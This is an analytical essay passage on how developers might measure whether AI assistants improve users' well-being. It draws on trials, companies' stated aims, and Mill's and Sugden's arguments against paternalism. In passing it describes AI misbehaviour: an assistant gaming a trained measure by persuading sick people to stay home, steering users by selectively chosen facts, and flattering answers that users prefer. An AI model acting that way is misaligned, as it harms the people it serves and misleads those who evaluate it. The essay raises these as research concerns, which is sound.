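A person who has lived with a choice knows things they didn't know when they made it. In *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being*, Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) want developers to train assistants on delayed signals such as reduced regret and progress towards the user's goals. They also explain why this is hard. If someone has 200 conversations with an assistant in a year and then says that it has been bad for them, that one piece of feedback doesn't show which conversations did the harm. Immediate ratings come after every answer, so training tends to follow them instead.

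Liang and colleagues avoided the delay by simulating outcomes. But in their study with real people, only buyers learned anything new before rating the service again. Regret in this study could therefore reveal a bad purchase but not a missed good one, and an assistant that talked every customer out of buying would have had no returns.

Liang and colleagues also used a separate score that shows this problem. It was −1 for a product that failed the requirement, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for a suitable product, depending on its price. The assistant trained on immediate ratings averaged −0.16, so its customers would have done better to buy nothing. The assistant trained on simulated outcomes averaged 0.43, but a developer who minimized regret alone would have rejected it in favour of the assistant that discouraged everyone.

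Surveys of current users can also mislead if people who are worse off are more likely to leave. Imagine that a service has 100 users, and half are better off for using it. Within a year, 10 of those 50 leave, as do 40 of the 50 who are worse off. If the company then surveys the remaining 50 users, it will find that 80% are better off, compared with 50% of everyone who joined.

Later endorsement is useful for detecting addiction when people come to regret what they did, and false belief when they learn the truth. It is least useful for detecting desires that have changed permanently, such as Bob's taste for conspiracy theories or the low expectations that some people learn early in life.

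### How people feel

Reports of feelings avoid the main problem that addiction poses for evidence from choices, because they measure liking rather than wanting. They have become a common way to evaluate chatbots. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with 2,302 British adults. Most participants spent 20 minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o, while a control group talked to it about hobbies. The researchers measured well-being before the conversation, immediately afterwards, and two to three weeks later, when about 95% of participants returned.

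By then, 75.6% of those who had received personal advice said they had followed it, compared with 59.5% of the control group, who had also picked up some suggestions. But the advice lowered well-being for a time, and after two to three weeks it had helped no more than chatting about hobbies. A developer would therefore have judged the advice a success if they counted how many people acted on it, harmful if they measured mood straight after the conversation, and no different from the hobby chat if they waited three weeks.

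The trial shows that people's readiness to follow advice is poor evidence that it helps them. Even among those with the most severe problems, 62% said they had followed it. The advice may still have been useful, since one conversation might solve a problem at work without changing a general measure of well-being. People whose chatbot had their personal details also reported higher well-being than those whose chatbot lacked them.

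Such studies need a control group. *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026) reports a trial of a single chatbot session for people upset about a breakup. Among the 173 people who answered a month later, distress had fallen by 9.84 points in the chatbot group and by 7.26 in the control group. The session seems to have helped, though this was an exploratory analysis, and about three-quarters of the improvement would have happened anyway. A company that only asked its users whether they felt better would have credited the chatbot with all of it.

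Reports of feelings can also mislead even when they are accurate. Anderson and colleagues give the example of an athlete who is in discomfort during training but proud of the result, so the answer depends on when the question is asked. People who hold comforting false beliefs may feel fine, like the man who thinks his false friend is a real one. Theories of welfare differ on whether his life is going well, and no survey will settle that. People also adapt their feelings, as well as their desires, to their circumstances, as the widows near Calcutta may have done.

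### What happens to people

A blood test doesn't depend on what the patient wants, believes or has learned to put up with, so measured outcomes can avoid all three defeaters. They can also provide rebutting evidence against a choice that looks sound in the record. In *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026) cite a year-long study of cancer specialists who used AI. The doctors became more productive at first but gradually lost expertise. A satisfaction rating would have recorded the gain but might well have missed the loss, since people don't always notice a skill fading while a tool replaces it.

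Developers mostly use outcomes to evaluate models, because outcomes arrive too late and too rarely to guide training directly. *Directional AI Advice* (2026) reports an experiment in which some patients had access to a chatbot until the end of a medical visit. Three to six months later, these patients were using outpatient care about as much as the others, but an effect on the tests they received had lasted. One explanation the paper offers is that a single exposure changed what patients asked their doctors for. If so, their later requests partly reflect the chatbot's influence, and a developer who treated them as independent evidence of what patients need would make the same mistake as Tom's video service.

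The same study shows the limits of such measurements. Researchers can count the tests a patient receives, but an extra test may catch a disease or lead to needless treatment, so somebody has to decide which outcomes matter and how much. Even when a patient's health clearly improves, the improvement may not have been worth giving up evenings in the pub with old friends. Once developers train a system on a measure, it may also learn to raise its score without helping anyone. An assistant rewarded for reducing visits to the doctor could succeed by persuading sick people to stay at home.

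Denton and colleagues group the effects worth tracking under thinking, relationships, emotions, and identity and agency. Their list draws on established theories of well-being, which is reasonable, but it means they assume a view of what is good for people before they measure anything. Nussbaum's list of capabilities likewise supplied such a view for judging adaptive preferences.

### Thinking it over

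We can also give people the facts and time to consider them, then use their conclusion as evidence. Developers could show raters expert comments on two answers before asking them to choose, or build an assistant that asks users questions before helping with a major decision. This applies the informed-desire reply, so it works best when the problem is false belief. It also helps with temptation, since people usually deliberate when they are away from the thing that tempts them.

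Its weakness is that somebody has to supply the facts. An assistant that selects them can steer the user's conclusion without saying anything false, and the user will feel that they reached it freely. A developer could check for this by randomly assigning people to advisers who lean in opposite directions, which is the same kind of test as for woodwork and gossip.

Deliberation may also change what people want instead of revealing it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues hold that people construct their preferences from reasons and values. Someone who thinks for a month about leaving her job may have had no settled preference to discover. Her conclusion could still be good evidence, provided it responds to how the job is affecting her life. Nadia's case is harder because she would weigh the facts about electrical work using values from the same upbringing that made her lose interest in it.

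### Standards for a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose to align AI systems with standards that depend on the system's job. A good librarian, for example, finds the book you ask for without first working out whether reading it will improve your life. A system with a narrow task would follow standards specific to that task, and a general assistant would follow an ideal of what a good assistant does. The people a system affects should negotiate and agree on its standards, so different systems could follow different ones. The aim is mutual benefit and limits on harm among people who will continue to disagree about values.

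Such standards can enter training through the guidelines that human raters follow, or through written principles that an AI judge applies. In the business-plan example, if the standard for an adviser is to point out serious omissions, the answer that mentions the missing staff costs scores higher even when 80 out of 100 users prefer the flattering one. This is true whether those users were mistaken or just enjoyed the praise.

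In the librarian's case, the standard removes the need to infer what is good for the reader. It specifies what the system should do, much as Russell's first principle did, and leaves the reader to judge what is good for them. This works less well for a general assistant that people consult about their marriages. Most of us would expect a good adviser to care how the advice turns out, so the assistant would again have to consider what is good for the person.

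Negotiating a standard protects against one person's errors better than against those of a whole society, because the people who negotiate it can share a false belief or an adapted desire. If a committee in Mill's England had written the standards for a girls' tutor, it might well have included teaching girls to be submissive, and many women would have agreed.

### What two companies say they aim for

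Anthropic trains its Claude models partly on *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes how the company wants them to behave. It tells Claude to give weight to users' long-term flourishing as well as their immediate interests. Claude should avoid flattery, and should not encourage people to use or rely on it more than is in their interest. It should be engaging only in the way a caring friend is, someone we go back to because they add something to our lives and not from compulsion.

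The test for acceptable reliance on Claude is whether the person "would endorse [it] on reflection". Writing code for someone is fine if they don't want to learn to write it themselves, but may not be if they have said they want to improve. This test is a version of later endorsement in which Claude has to predict the endorsement instead of waiting for it. It should work well for compulsive use, which people often disown when they think about it. It will work less well when adaptation has shaped what the person would endorse on reflection.

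OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025) said that the company cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether users did what they came for, and that less time in the product is often a sign of success. OpenAI added reminders to take a break during long sessions. It also said that after the GPT-4o episode it had changed how it uses feedback and was improving how it measures long-term usefulness.

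But OpenAI also watches whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because this shows that ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to". Returning is a choice, so addiction can distort this evidence too. The company might learn more from its break reminders if it counted how many users stop when they see one, as Kleinberg and colleagues suggest.

Both documents state aims, but neither reports that users' lives have gone better as a result. Askell and colleagues say that training is difficult and that Claude may not always live up to the description. To show whether users' lives go better, a company would have to compare randomly assigned groups over weeks or months, as Luettgau and colleagues did with GPT-4o.

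### The case for leaving choices alone

Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) gives several reasons for developers not to conclude from all this evidence that they know better than their users. Mill argued that each person has by far the greatest interest in their own well-being, and that even the most ordinary person knows their own feelings and circumstances far better than anyone else can. He wrote that when the public interferes with purely personal conduct, it probably does so wrongly and in the wrong place. He also thought that people develop their judgement only by using it, so choosing for them does harm even when the choice is correct.

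To illustrate the point about odds with invented figures, suppose that 80 out of 100 people know which of two options is better for them, and that a system judges correctly 75% of the time, with independent errors. The system would disagree with 35 people, 20 of whom would be right. If it overrode everyone it disagreed with, it would do harm more often than good, even though most of its judgments are correct.

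The economist Robert Sugden goes further, arguing that there may be no true preference behind a person's choices for anyone to recover. A man who takes cake when the cafeteria puts cake at the front, and fruit when it puts fruit there, need not have made any error. Many behavioural economists try to work out what people would prefer if they made no mistakes, as Beshears and colleagues do with normative preferences. Sugden, with Gerardo Infante and Guilhem Lecouteux, objected that this assumes each of us contains a perfectly rational agent with consistent preferences that our psychology interferes with. In his later book *The Community of Advantage* (2018), Sugden would therefore judge economic arrangements by the opportunities they give people to get whatever they turn out to want, consistent or not.

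Nobody can separate people's goals from their errors without adding assumptions, and if designers supply those assumptions, their own values may come in with them. Many people would agree with Milli and colleagues' tie-break, which favoured civility, but the same technique could favour a company's politics or products. A company's claim to serve users' deeper interests is also harder to check than a claim to give them what they click on.

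Mill's argument depends partly on facts that may be changing. An assistant that has talked with someone every day for a year may know a good deal about their circumstances. If the system in the example judged correctly 95% of the time, it would disagree with people in 23 cases and be right in 19 of them. Mill's point about interest still applies, however, because the company that runs the assistant earns money from its use, and knowing more about a person can also help it do that.

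Mill also allowed others to offer a person considerations to aid their judgement, and even to press these on them, provided that the person makes the final decision. If a man is about to step onto a bridge that is certain to collapse, we may pull him back, because he doesn't want to fall into the river. If the bridge is only dangerous, we should warn him and let him decide, unless he is a child, delirious, or in "some state of excitement or absorption" that prevents him from reflecting. The man in the first case has a false belief, and the exception in the second could cover some compulsive use. A frank answer about a business plan is well within these limits, since it doesn't override anyone's decision.

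Sugden's criterion gives less guidance on how an assistant should answer a question. The assistant can offer ten answers, but one must come first, and people will mostly read that one. A feed must also order its posts, and since no order is neutral, designers can't keep their values out entirely. They can make their choices visible and easy to reverse. People may also want fewer opportunities, as when most participants in the phone experiment set limits on their own use, and Sugden's argument allows a company to offer such limits.

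Anderson and colleagues try to answer the objection by making long-term well-being an optional mode. The user would choose whether the assistant acts as a *concierge*, which does what they ask, a *collaborator*, which thinks with them, or a *coach*, which challenges them. The assistant would have to explain any disagreement, and the user could overrule it. They note that heavy-handed guidance can provoke resistance, so leaving the choice to the user may also work better than insisting.

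Offering an optional mode respects the people who turn it on. But turning it on is a choice like any other, and some of the people who would gain most see no reason to do it. The woman who asked a chatbot about her quarrel, for example, thinks she has already had an honest answer.
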